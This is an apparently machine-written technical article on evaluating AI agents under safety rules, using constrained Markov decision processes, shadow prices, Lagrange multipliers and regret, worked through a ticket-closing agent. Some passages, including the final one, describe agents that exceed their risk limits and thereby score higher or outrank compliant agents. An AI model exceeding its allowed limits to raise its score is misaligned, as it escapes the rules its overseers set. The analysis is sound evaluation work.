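# Measuring how efficiently agents achieve goals under safety constraints

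## What a safety rule does to an agent's options

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps. Most current agents consist of a large language model and a set of tools. The model reads the task, calls a tool (such as a search engine, a database or an email account), and uses the result to choose the next step. The organisations that run these agents place limits on them. For example, an agent may need approval before spending money, or have to stay under a set number of risky operations a day. Such limits usually reduce how much work agents get done, and evaluators want to know by how much and why.

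The drop in output is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Part of it comes from the rule, which removes some ways of doing the job, and part may come from the agent making poor use of the ways that remain. An agent that breaks the rule may show hardly any drop. Older disciplines have studied similar problems. Learning theory measures how far a decision-maker falls short of a better choice, constrained optimisation measures how much the best achievable result would improve if a limit were relaxed slightly, and the economics of efficiency compares firms with the best that anyone could do with the same inputs. All three approaches require an exact account of what a rule removes.

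### Policies, goals and rules

Suppose an agent closes support tickets for a software company. It has three procedures and can divide its time among them in any proportion. A risky act might be changing a customer's account without a second check.

| Procedure | Tickets closed per hour | Risky acts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0 |
| Standard | 8 | 1 |
| Fast | 10 | 4 |

A *policy* is the agent's full way of choosing actions: what it will do, or with what probability, in every situation it may meet. "Always use the standard procedure" is a policy, and so is "standard in the morning, careful after lunch". Nobody could write out the policy of a language-model agent in this way. It results from the model, its instructions, its tools and the program that connects them, and a change to any of these can change the policy. (The written policies of an organisation are a different thing,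 and "rules" is the safer word for those.)

The *goal value* of a policy is the expected amount of the goal it achieves, in stated units. This is an average over many runs, since any single hour may bring easy or hard tickets. For the office agent, the unit is tickets closed per hour, and the policy of always using the standard procedure has a goal value of 8.

The *feasible set* is all the policies that a given set of rules allows. A *budget rule* allows a risky act up to a stated amount, d. A *ban* is the case d = 0, which allows none of the act. Budget rules are common in practice. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, lists explicit limits on tool calls, cost or exposure among the usual devices for safer planning. A *condition* is one experimental setting, defined by its tasks, resources and rules. Two conditions used to measure the effect of a rule should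 differ only in that rule.

### The constrained Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model for such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states the agent's world can be in, the actions the agent can take, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. ("Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.) The constrained version adds a cost, which accumulates whenever the agent does something risky, and the rule limits the total. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a driver who wants to reach a destination without leaving the road, speeding or hitting other cars. For the office agent, the reward is 1 for each closed ticket and the cost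 is 1 for each risky act.

The problem is then to find

$$V^*(d)=\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c_t\Big]\le d .$$

Here π is a policy, r_t and c_t are the reward and the risk at step t, and E is the average over many runs under that policy. The *restricted best*, V\*(d), is the highest expected total reward among all policies whose expected total risk is at most d. The *unrestricted best* is the highest expected total reward without that limit on risk.

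The standard reference for the model is a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, which its publisher, Routledge, describes as a study of a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. In 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed the model as the standard way to state safety requirements for agents that learn by trial and error. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language-model agents. It gives all the steps of an agent's workflow one shared risk budget, so a risky early step leaves less of the budget for later ones.

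The restricted best is easy to calculate for the office agent. If risky acts are banned, only the careful procedure remains, so V\*(0) = 5. A limit of one risky act an hour allows the standard procedure all day, so V\*(1) = 8, and a limit of four allows the fast one, so V\*(4) = 10. Between these limits, the agent does best by dividing its time between the two neighbouring procedures, so V\* is a series of straight line segments. For example, when d = 2, spending two-thirds of the time on standard and one-third on fast yields about 8.7 tickets. An even split between careful and fast uses the same two risky acts but yields only 7.5.

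Mixtures of this kind can do better than any single procedure that complies. With d = 0.5, only the careful procedure complies on its own, and it yields 5 tickets, but using the careful and standard procedures half the time each also complies and yields 6.5. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that involves no chance or mixing, but a constrained one may not. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post, gives an example with a left state and a right state. An agent that starts on the right earns 1 on both of two tallies. An agent that starts on the left can stay there and earn nothing, or move right, which adds 1 to the main tally and subtracts 1 from the other. The second tally must not average below zero. Suppose three starts in four are on the left. Always moving breaks the rule, while never moving complies and earns an average of 0.25 on the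 main tally. Moving one time in three just complies and earns 0.5, so an evaluator who looked only at fixed choices would put the restricted best at half its true value.

Instead of setting a limit, one could subtract a penalty for each risky act and have the agent maximise the result. Ray and colleagues object that no formula turns a safety requirement into the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing useful. When the office agent loses half a ticket per risky act, the fast procedure still scores highest (10 − 2 = 8, against 7.5 for standard and 5 for careful), and the company gets four risky acts an hour. The standard procedure scores highest at a penalty of one ticket, and the careful one at four. With a limit, a company that wants at most one risky act an hour can set d = 1. A limit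 also keeps the counts of tickets and risky acts separate, which anyone who later wants to tell good work from rule-breaking will need.

The limit in the formula applies to an average, which can be misleading. An office agent that works fast for one hour and carefully for the next three averages one risky act an hour, even though all four occurred in the first hour. Pan and colleagues worry about a worse case, in which nearly every run is harmless and a very few are disastrous. A failure that occurs once in a thousand runs and does 500 units of damage adds only half a unit to the average. They therefore give the worst outcomes extra weight when they check whether an agent meets the limit. Ray and colleagues mention other limits that fit the same framework, such as a limit on the probability that total cost exceeds some level. The office example avoids this problem by assuming that all risky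 acts are equally bad and that the company cares about their average number per hour.

### Fewer options cannot raise the best

If the company now tightens its rule, some policies leave the feasible set and none enter it. The best remaining policy was already available before, so the old best must have been at least as good. More generally, if every policy in the set A also belongs to the set B, the highest goal value in A cannot exceed the highest in B. Therefore, V\*(d) never falls as d grows.

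Optimisation courses teach this result as relaxation, which involves loosening limits rather than adding them. *Relaxations* (Bricker, 2000), a set of lecture notes, defines a relaxation of a problem as a second problem whose feasible set contains the first one's and whose objective is nowhere worse. The best solution of the second problem is then at least as good as the best of the first. Bricker adds that if the best solution of the relaxed problem also satisfies the original limits and has the same value in both problems, it solves the original as well. So a rule can remove a great many policies without lowering the best achievable result. For example, a budget of five risky acts an hour leaves the office agent's best result at 10, because the fast procedure needs only four.

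A rule can also leave an agent with no permitted policy. If every way of closing a ticket involved some risky act, a ban on those acts would leave no policy that both complied and closed tickets. If the agent also had no option to stand idle, the ban would leave no policy at all, and so no restricted best to compare anything with. Efroni and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that at least one policy satisfies the limits. For the office agent, the careful procedure is such a policy.

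The proof holds only if the objective and everything else stay fixed. If the company bans risky acts and also buys a faster ticket system, the best attainable result may well improve. A rule may also improve it by changing how people outside the company behave. Customers who learn that the agent can no longer touch their accounts unchecked might share information more readily, and tickets would then close sooner even though the rule has shrunk the feasible set.

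### A real agent's score can go either way

The argument compares the best policy under the rule with the best policy without it, but a real agent may follow neither. For example, an office agent that spends half its time working carefully and half working fast might close 7.5 tickets an hour. If a rule requires it to use only the standard procedure, it closes 8, even though the best attainable rate falls from 10 to 8. The agent improves because the rule, while removing better options, also prevents it from choosing worse ones.

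The clearest evidence that something like this happens in practice comes from studies of tool lists. These studies don't test safety rules, but a shorter tool list takes options away much as a rule does. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on a benchmark with fifteen tools, eight of them distractors. It then cut the list for each type of task to the tools that had contributed most to earlier answers, without retraining the models. Accuracy rose for all eight models, by 3.8 to 25 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on which tools were removed. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, scored 69.6% with all the tools, 82.9% with the well-chosen subset and 23.4% with a random one.

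*MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran the comparison in the other direction, giving each model first the minimum set of tools that a task required and then more than 220 tools at once. Most of the models did worse with the larger set; DeepSeek-V3 fell from 46.8% to 32.2%. But Qwen3-235B-2507 rose from 44.8% to 53.2%, and Claude 4 Sonnet hardly changed. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages are out of date, but they still show that adding tools can help some models and hurt others. Lei and colleagues suggest that the larger set let the more capable models find solutions that were impossible with the minimum set.

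In other experiments, restricting the agent's options made little difference to success or did modest harm. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) reports tests with 100 tools in which showing the model only the tool it needed next at each step kept success near perfect and cut the text it had to process by about 90%. Filters that only shortened the list by relevance did worse. *Dynamic Harness Search* (2026) describes a trained system that sets up agents, instructions and tools for each question. Accuracy fell by 9.1% when the system could choose only instructions, and by 1.5% when it could choose only tools. The system was not retrained for these narrower choices, so some of the loss may reflect what it learned with the full set.

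*Agentic Performance at the Edge* (2026) offers a plausible explanation of why fewer options can either hurt or help an agent. A model with too few actions cannot resolve ambiguities in the task, while one with too many varies more between runs and accumulates more errors. However, the prompt includes a description of each tool, so studies of tool lists cannot fully separate the effect of having fewer tools from the effect of a shorter prompt. Safety rules can introduce the opposite confounder, because a written rule makes the prompt longer.

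Agents also respond differently to the same limit. Ray and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach targets while avoiding hazards in eighteen environments, and compared each training method with an agent trained without a limit. Two methods that adjusted a penalty during training kept 24% and 33% of the unrestricted agent's reward and came close to obeying the limit. A third kept 78%, but its overshoot of the limit was 59% as large as the unrestricted agent's. The limit alone cannot explain the difference between 24% and 33%, because it was the same for both methods. The 78% is even harder to interpret, because some of that reward may have come from ignoring the limit.

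### Nine tickets, then six

The company runs its office agent under three conditions, with the same kinds of tickets and the same hours in each. Condition A has no rule, condition B allows one risky act an hour, and condition C bans risky acts.

| Condition | Rule | Best attainable (tickets per hour) | Agent's result (tickets per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 10 | 9 |
| B | At most 1 risky act an hour | 8 | 6 |
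| C | No risky acts | 5 | 4.5 |

The agent complies in B and C, so none of its tickets there came from breaking the rule. The lower numbers could mean that the rule limits how many tickets can be closed, that the agent works less well under the rule, or both. The last column doesn't show which. A manager who looks only at that column will probably conclude that the budget rule reduces output by three tickets an hour, which would be right if the agent worked as well under the rule as without it. The agent also fell short in condition A, where it closed 9 of 10 possible tickets.

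The company has a financial interest in knowing how much of the fall from 9 tickets to 6 is due to the rule and how much is due to the agent. It can recover the tickets lost because of the rule only by loosening the rule or finding a better procedure. Better training or clearer instructions might recover those lost because of the agent, at no extra risk to customers.

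## The price of tightening a rule

Before the company loosens a rule, it will want to know how many tickets it would gain. Raising the limit from 0 to 0.1 risky acts an hour lets the office agent spend a tenth of its time on the standard procedure, so the restricted best rises from 5 tickets to 5.3. Raising the limit from 2 to 2.1 adds only about 0.07 of a ticket. The gain per unit of loosening is the rule's *shadow price*, which is the slope of the graph of V\*(d) against d.

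| Limit d (risky acts per hour) | Restricted best V\*(d) | Shadow price (tickets per risky act) |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 5 + 3d | 3 |
| Between 1 and 4 | 8 + ⅔(d − 1) | ⅔ |
| Above 4 | 10 | 0 |

Each point on such a graph is the solution to a separate optimisation problem, and for most agents it is impractical to solve many of them. Solving the problem at one point with Lagrange multipliers also gives the graph's slope there.

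### Turning the limit into a charge

Let R(π) be the goal value of a policy and C(π) its expected risk. The *Lagrangian* combines the two:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0 .$$

The number λ is the *multiplier*. A policy pays λ tickets for each risky act above the limit and receives λ for each one below it, so a policy that complies never scores lower on L than its own goal value. The highest value of L over all policies, including those that break the rule, is therefore at least as high as the restricted best:

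$$g(\lambda)=\max_{\pi}L(\pi,\lambda)\;\ge\;V^*(d).$$

Every multiplier gives an upper bound on V\*(d), and the *dual problem* is to find the lowest of these bounds. Suppose the limit is 0.5. When λ = 1, the standard procedure scores highest, and the bound is 8 − 1 + 0.5 = 7.5. When λ = 4, the careful procedure scores highest, and the bound is 5 + 2 = 7. When λ = 3, the bound is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5, which equals the restricted best, so no other multiplier can give a lower one. The difference between the lowest bound and V\*(d) is called the *duality gap*, and it is zero in this example.

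When there is no gap, four conditions identify a best policy π\* and its multiplier λ\*. They are a version of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a set of lecture notes, explains for smooth problems:

- π\* has the highest value of L when the multiplier is λ\*.
- π\* complies, so C(π\*) ≤ d.
- λ\* is not negative.
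- λ\*(C(π\*) − d) = 0.

If all four conditions hold, then every complying policy π satisfies R(π) ≤ L(π, λ\*) ≤ L(π\*, λ\*) = R(π\*), so none can beat π\*. For the office agent with d = 0.5 and λ = 3, the careful and standard procedures both score 5 tickets after the penalty, while the fast one scores −2. An even split between careful and standard also scores 5 and uses exactly the allowed half a risky act an hour, so it meets all four conditions.

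The last condition is called *complementary slackness*. Either the best policy uses the whole budget or the multiplier is zero. With a limit of five risky acts an hour, the best policy doesn't use the whole budget, so the multiplier is zero. Using the whole budget doesn't guarantee that a looser rule would help. At d = 4 the best policy uses all of it, yet loosening the rule brings no improvement.

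These conditions also show when a fixed penalty and a limit lead to the same behaviour. A penalty of one ticket per risky act makes the standard procedure best because one lies between ⅔ and 3, the prices on either side of d = 1. *UtilityBench* (2026), a benchmark for language models, derives a penalty this way from a budget for needless refusals, meaning refusals of questions the model could have answered. One budget has one multiplier, so the benchmark deducts the same amount for every needless refusal, however harmful a wrong answer to that question would have been.

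### Why the multiplier equals the slope

Suppose π\* and λ\* meet the four conditions at the limit d, and the company changes the limit to d′. The only part of the Lagrangian that changes is the term λd. If the multiplier stays at λ\*, the highest value of L therefore changes by exactly λ\*(d′ − d). That highest value is still an upper bound on the restricted best, so

$$V^*(d')\;\le\;V^*(d)+\lambda^*\,(d'-d).$$

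In other words, a straight line with slope λ\* touches the graph of V\* at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. If the graph has a single slope at d, that slope must be λ\*, which is called the *envelope result*. The same inequality limits how much an agent can gain by exceeding its budget.

Lee derives the result with calculus. When a binding limit moves, the best solution moves with it, and the objective changes by λ\* times the change in the constrained quantity. That quantity must change by exactly as much as the limit did, so Lee doesn't need to work out how the solution changes. *Duality in Optimization* (2026), a visual tutorial, similarly explains "shadow price" as the value of being able to move the solution past a binding limit.

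The prediction applies to the best policy for the new limit. If the company raises the limit from 0.5 to 0.6 and the office agent carries on as before, the agent closes no extra tickets. To close the predicted extra 0.3 of a ticket, it has to spend more time on the standard procedure.

A shadow price is measured in units of the objective per unit of the limit. Here V\* and d are both rates per hour, so the price is in tickets per risky act. In Lee's example, the objective is a cost in dollars and the limit is in kilowatts, so the price is in dollars per kilowatt. The number depends on the choice of units, so counting risky acts by the hundred would turn a price of 3 into 300. Ranking a rule that limits risky acts against one that limits spending by their prices requires first deciding how much spending is as bad as one risky act.

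The company can also use the price to set a limit, because it is measured in tickets per risky act. Suppose the company thinks a risky act does as much harm as losing one ticket. It should then allow one risky act an hour rather than ban them all. Up to that limit, each act allows three more tickets, but beyond it, each act allows only two-thirds of a ticket.

### Diminishing returns and kinks

In the office example, the price falls from 3 to ⅔ to 0 as the budget grows. It can never rise if the agent can mix policies. If the agent tosses a fair coin at the start to choose between the best policies for two limits, its expected goal value and expected risk are both halfway between those of the two policies. The restricted best at the halfway limit must therefore be at least this good. The same argument with a biased coin covers the other limits between the two. A function with this property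 is *concave*, meaning its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for constrained Markov decision processes without relying on a coin toss at the start. The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, which records how much of the time the agent spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. Goal value and risk are both weighted sums over this record, and any mixture of two such records is itself the record of a single policy. V\* is therefore concave, and there is no duality gap as long as some policy meets the limit with room to spare, a requirement known as Slater's condition. This was not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policies themselves, and non-convex problems often have gaps.

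A trade-off curve of the same shape appears in other fields. *Safety-Performance Frontiers in Data-Driven Monopoly Pricing* (Feng, 2026) studies a seller who sets prices from past sales data. A safety budget limits the worst revenue shortfall under one set of possible changes in customers, and the seller tries to keep the shortfall small under a broader set. A larger budget never worsens the shortfall under the broader set. Each added unit of budget improves it by no more than the previous unit did, because the seller can randomise between whole pricing policies.

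The office agent's graph has a kink at d = 1, so the multiplier there is not unique. Condition B, which allows one risky act an hour, is at this kink. The bound g(λ) equals 8 for every λ from ⅔ to 3, so all of these values solve the dual problem. *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) uses the general version of this fact, that any slope between those on the left and right of a kink is a valid multiplier. The lower end, ⅔, is how many tickets the agent gains per risky act if the rule is loosened slightly, and the upper end, 3, is how many it loses per risky act if the rule is tightened slightly. Optimisation software might return any value in this range, so an evaluator should report both ends.

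A ban sets d = 0, at the edge of the graph. There, any multiplier of 3 or more gives the correct bound of 5, so the multiplier has no upper limit. Slater's condition fails because no policy can have fewer than zero risky acts. Zaccaria, Jordan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that the multiplier is at most twice the largest possible total reward divided by the margin by which some policy stays under the limit. This bound grows to infinity as the margin shrinks to zero. A similar argument applies to the office agent at d = 1. The careful procedure stays one risky act under the limit and closes three fewer tickets than the restricted best, so the multiplier cannot exceed 3.

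### What a ban costs

For a large change in a rule, the cost is the sum of the prices along the way:

$$V^*(b)-V^*(a)=\int_a^b \lambda(u)\,du .$$

Replacing a ban with a limit of four risky acts adds 5 tickets to the best possible result, 3 from the first act and ⅔ from each of the other three. The ban's rule cost is therefore 5 tickets, the unrestricted best of 10 minus the restricted best of 5. Condition B's rule cost is only 2 tickets, the gain from raising the limit beyond d = 1.

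No single price gives these totals. An evaluator who found the price at d = 2 and multiplied it by two would predict that a ban loses about 1.3 tickets, but the true loss is about 3.7. At d = 5 the price is zero, so a ban would appear to lose no tickets. Someone who started from the ban and used a price of 3 would expect to gain 12 tickets by allowing four risky acts, which is more than the office agent can close in an hour under any rule. Because the graph lies on or below the line, any error from using one price understates the loss from tightening a rule or overstates the gain from loosening it. Lee warns that multipliers are only local estimates, since a large change can alter which limits bind.

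Published safety studies usually compare an agent under a ban with an agent under no rule. This is the largest possible change in the rule, so a multiplier measured at either end poorly predicts its effect.

### Several rules at once

An agent usually works under several rules, so V\* depends on several limits. Each multiplier is the gain from loosening one limit while the others stay fixed. For small changes, the effects of changing several limits can be added up, as long as the graph has no kink at that point. For large changes, the loss from one rule depends on which others are already in force.

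Suppose the office agent can settle a billing complaint quickly by changing the account without a second check or by issuing a credit without approval. With both methods available, it can settle at most 10 tickets an hour. If the company forbids either one, the agent can mostly use the other, and the maximum falls to 9. If the company forbids both, the maximum falls to 5. The account rule lowers the maximum by 1 ticket an hour if the company introduces it first and by 4 if it introduces it second, and the same is true of the credit rule. Both figures are correct, but only the combined reduction of 5 is independent of the order.

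An evaluator who has to divide the total between the rules can average each rule's contribution over the possible orders. This average is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint venture among its members. With two rules there are two orders, so each rule's share is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. The shares always add up to the total, and rules with identical effects get identical shares.

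However, 2.5 is not the answer to any question the company is likely to ask. Dropping one rule while keeping the other would gain 4 tickets, and adopting only one in the first place would lose 1. The shares also depend on how the company writes its rules. Suppose it splits the credit rule into two clauses, either of which alone has the full effect. The agent is allowed to do the same things as before, but the account rule's share rises from 2.5 to 3, and each clause gets 1. The calculation also requires finding the restricted best for every combination of rules, which means solving 1,024 separate problems for ten rules.

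Duplicate rules also make shadow prices misleading. One of Lee's exercises minimises a number x under two limits that both require x not to be negative, the second with both sides doubled. The multipliers on the two limits can be 1 and 0, 0 and ½, or any of infinitely many other pairs. Yet loosening only one limit doesn't lower the minimum, because the other still holds. An organisation with overlapping safety rules could wrongly conclude from such multipliers that one rule reduces performance and another does not.

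### Where the price breaks down

These results depend on the agent being able to mix procedures. Suppose the company requires the office agent to use only one. V\* then rises in steps. It is 5 until d = 1, 8 until d = 4, and 10 after that. With a limit of 0.5, the best single procedure achieves 5, but the lowest bound from the dual problem is still 6.5, which leaves a gap of 1.5 tickets. The multiplier is still 3, but raising the limit to 0.6 would gain nothing, because a change in the limit has no effect unless it reaches the next step.

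Real agents use neural networks, which can represent many policies but not all of them. Paternain and colleagues show that this limit matters little if the network can closely approximate any policy in every state. The error in the occupation measure is then at most the approximation error divided by one minus the discount factor, so the bound grows as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. Nobody has shown that a language-model agent under a fixed set of instructions can approximate every policy this closely.

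Gaps can also appear when a rule limits something other than an expected total. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study rules that limit the highest cost at any moment of a run, and give a counterexample small enough to work by hand. The agent has two actions. Stopping earns 4, carries no cost and ends the run. Continuing earns 8, carries a cost of 0.5 and leaves the agent where it was, free to choose again. Each step's reward counts for 90% as much as the one before. If the agent stops with the same probability p at every step, then

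$$R(p)=\frac{8-4p}{0.1+0.9p},\qquad \text{expected peak cost}=\frac{1-p}{2}.$$

A limit of 0.4 on the expected peak requires p to be at least 0.2. The reward falls as p rises, so the best choice is p = 0.2, which gives a reward of 7.2/0.28, or about 25.7. In the dual problem, the Lagrangian for any multiplier λ is highest at one of the two extremes, because R(p) is convex. Never stopping gives 80 − 0.1λ, and stopping at once gives 4 + 0.4λ. The dual bound is lowest where the two are equal, at λ = 152. Its value there is 64.8, about two and a half times what the agent can achieve. (The paper prints the multiplier as −152 because of a sign error, which does not affect the bound.)

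The figure of 64.8 is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 4. An agent could earn it by tossing a weighted coin once, before the run, to choose between continuing for ever (80% probability) and stopping at once (20%). Its expected peak cost would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which meets the limit. The agent that decides afresh at each step also incurs the cost in 80% of runs, but it soon stops, and stopping afterwards doesn't lower a peak that has already occurred. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute the gap to a loss of convexity in the occupation measure. In this example, an agent could close it by remembering the result of one coin toss.

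The multiplier also understates how much the best reward changes with the rule. At the limit of 0.4, loosening the rule raises the best reward at a rate of about 194 per unit of peak cost, but the multiplier is 152. It is the slope of a straight line between the two extremes, and this agent cannot achieve the trade-offs along that line.

A different failure occurs when no policy can satisfy a rule. Paternain and colleagues assign such rules a best value of minus infinity. If the office agent lost its careful procedure and could not stand idle, no policy could meet a limit of 0.5, and the bound from the dual problem would keep falling as λ grew. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), which plans the movements of self-driving cars, uses a growing multiplier as a warning signal. It gives each state its own multiplier and treats zero as safe, a finite value as on the boundary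 and an infinite value as unsafe. In practice, it counts anything above a chosen threshold as infinite. A very large multiplier may therefore mean that tightening the rule greatly reduces the best value or that no policy can satisfy the rule, so an evaluator has to check whether any policy complies before reporting the multiplier as a price.

### Multipliers learned in training

Many training methods for safe agents adjust a multiplier as they go. After each round, they raise it if the agent exceeded the limit and lower it if the agent stayed under:

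$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(C-d)\big),$$

where C is the risk measured in that round and η sets the size of the step. It is tempting to read the current value of λ as the shadow price, but the office agent shows why this can go wrong. Let d = 0.5 and η = 0.2, and start at λ = 2.95. The standard procedure scores 5.05 after the charge and the careful one 5, so the agent uses the standard procedure all the time and commits one risky act an hour. The multiplier rises to 3.05. Now the careful procedure scores higher, the agent commits no risky acts, and the multiplier returns to 2.95. The cycle repeats for ever. Averaged over many rounds, the multiplier is 3, the agent commits half a risky act an hour, and it closes 6.5 tickets, all of which are the right answers. But if training stops after any one round, the result is an agent that always breaks the rule or one that closes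 1.5 tickets fewer than it could.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen even when there is no duality gap. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region between them. Choosing between the available moves with equal probability solves the problem. No fixed set of multipliers is guaranteed to lead to that policy, because other policies that neglect one of the two required regions score just as well. They therefore keep updating the multipliers while the agent runs. They prove that the agent then meets the constraints in the long run and comes close to the best attainable result, with a shortfall that shrinks with the step size.

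In real training, the swings are larger because the agent learns slowly. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update sets the multiplier by adding up past violations. The multiplier therefore lags a quarter of a cycle behind the violations and peaks just as the agent comes back within the limit. Even a multiplier that starts at the right value can drift away from it, because the policy is only partly optimised at each round. Stooke and colleagues reduce the swings by making the multiplier also respond to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing.

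Instability remains a problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as widely recognised even for methods with a single multiplier, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more elaborate controller to damp the oscillation. The guarantees are also often limited. For example, those of Zaccaria and colleagues hold on average over all training rounds, so they do not cover the final policy.

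Before treating a learned multiplier as a price, an evaluator should at least check that the multiplier has stopped changing, that the agent stays within the limit, and that further training at the same penalty no longer improves the score. A more direct test is to retrain the agent at a slightly different limit and compare the results. This measures how the agent's own goal value changes with the limit, which matches the slope of V\* only if the agent is close to optimal at both limits.

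*CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies the price interpretation of multipliers to a system of three language-model agents. Together they answer questions from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. One agent chooses which links to include, another follows paths through them, and the last selects the text that a language model will read. The system has separate budgets for changes to the set of links, for steps and for tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes), each with its own multiplier. These budgets limit resources rather than risk, but the mathematics is the same. *CLAUSE* interprets the multiplier for steps as the gain in accuracy from allowing one more step on average, and the multiplier for tokens as the gain per extra token.

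That interpretation is correct for an optimal policy, but the paper's test of the budgets suggests that training had not reached one. The system satisfied its limits at a rate of 0.34, against 0.117 for a version without multipliers, and its average step cost was 0.738, above the budget of 0.7. Because the budget was still exceeded, the update rule would keep raising the multiplier, so the reported value of 0.004 does not yet measure the price of tightening the budget.

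Another of their comparisons is even harder to explain with a shadow price. Without multipliers, the system used 28% more links than the full system but answered fewer questions correctly (85.0% compared with 87.3%). A positive price would mean that extra links improve the best attainable accuracy. The version without multipliers could have done everything the full system did, so its accuracy was at least 2.3 percentage points below the best it could have reached. A shadow price cannot measure that shortfall, because it describes only the best policy at each limit.

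## Regret when the best allowed policy differs

The company's agent closes 9 tickets an hour without a rule and 6 when a rule allows it at most one risky act. The best attainable rates are 10 and 8, so the agent falls short by 1 ticket an hour without the rule and by 2 with it. Learning theorists call this shortfall *regret*, defined as the goal value of a comparison policy minus that of the agent's policy.

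When there is no safety constraint, regret is naturally measured against the best possible policy. Adding a constraint makes several comparison policies reasonable, and each gives a different regret for the same agent. A regret figure therefore means little unless the evaluator names the comparison policy.

### Choosing the comparison

| Comparison policy | A: no rule | B: at most 1 risky act an hour | C: no risky acts |
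|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted best (10 tickets) | 1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Restricted best (10, 8 and 5 tickets) | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Trusted baseline: the careful procedure (5 tickets) | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

Regret against the unrestricted best is the total number of tickets the company forgoes. It is a poor measure of the agent, because even a perfect agent would have a regret of 5 under the ban. Regret against the restricted best measures how well the agent uses its allowed options. The difference between the two is the number of tickets forgone because of the rule, which is 0, 2 and 5 in the three conditions.

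The manager asked about the fall from 9 tickets to 6. The rule accounts for 2 of the 3 lost tickets, and the agent's poorer use of its options accounts for the other. The ban lowers the best attainable rate by 5 tickets, but the agent closes only 4.5 fewer than it does without a rule, because it works half a ticket closer to the best rate. Whether it works better under the ban depends on the unit. Its shortfall is 0.5 tickets out of 5 under the ban and 1 out of 10 without a rule, but both are 10%. Normalised benchmark scores use such fractions.

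An evaluator who also counts risky acts can compare the agent with the best policy at the risk it actually took, V\*(C(π)), to see whether the agent achieved as much as possible for that risk. Suppose the agent in condition B closes 6 tickets an hour and commits one risky act every three hours. The best policy at that level of risk also closes 6, so the agent's whole shortfall of 2 tickets comes from leaving most of the budget unused. If the agent instead commits one risky act an hour, it uses the whole budget, and the best policy at that level closes 8, so the agent closes 2 fewer tickets than it could have for the same risk. The company might tell an overcautious agent that it is allowed to use the budget, but that would not help an agent that already uses all of it.

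A company with a working procedure may only want to know whether the agent does at least as well. Suppose it trusts the careful procedure, which complies in all three conditions, and uses it as the baseline. Negative regret then means the agent did better than the procedure. In condition B the agent closes one more ticket an hour than the baseline, but under the ban it closes half a ticket fewer, so the company would do better to follow the careful procedure all the time.

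Research on *conservative exploration* turns this comparison into a requirement for agents that learn on the job. The version in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) starts from the condition

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,t\,r_b\qquad\text{for every } t,$$

where r_i is the reward at step i, r_b is the baseline's reward per step, and α is the fraction the learner may lose. If α = 0.1, the office agent must always have closed at least 4.5 tickets for each hour worked. After nine hours of the careful procedure it has closed 45, which is all that the condition requires after ten. It can therefore spend the tenth hour on an untested procedure, even one that might close no tickets. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) describes this as building a budget for exploration by playing the baseline.

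A learner cannot guarantee that it will never do worse than its baseline, so α must be above zero. The comparison is also harder when actions have lasting effects, because the learner may reach a state the baseline would never have reached. For example, an office agent that experiments all morning may face a longer queue in the afternoon than the baseline would.

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) bounds regret by the regret of an ordinary learner plus a term for this caution. That term grows as α shrinks, and it is smaller when the baseline is close to the best policy. Efroni and colleagues consider such algorithms too conservative to perform well in practice. The condition also protects the number of tickets rather than the customers, so an agent could satisfy it while committing many risky acts, unless the company limits those separately.

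### Beating the restricted best

Suppose that in condition B the agent closes 8.5 tickets an hour but commits two risky acts, one more than the rule allows. Its regret against the best allowed policy is 8 − 8.5 = −0.5. Ranking agents by regret would put it above every agent that complies, including a perfect one.

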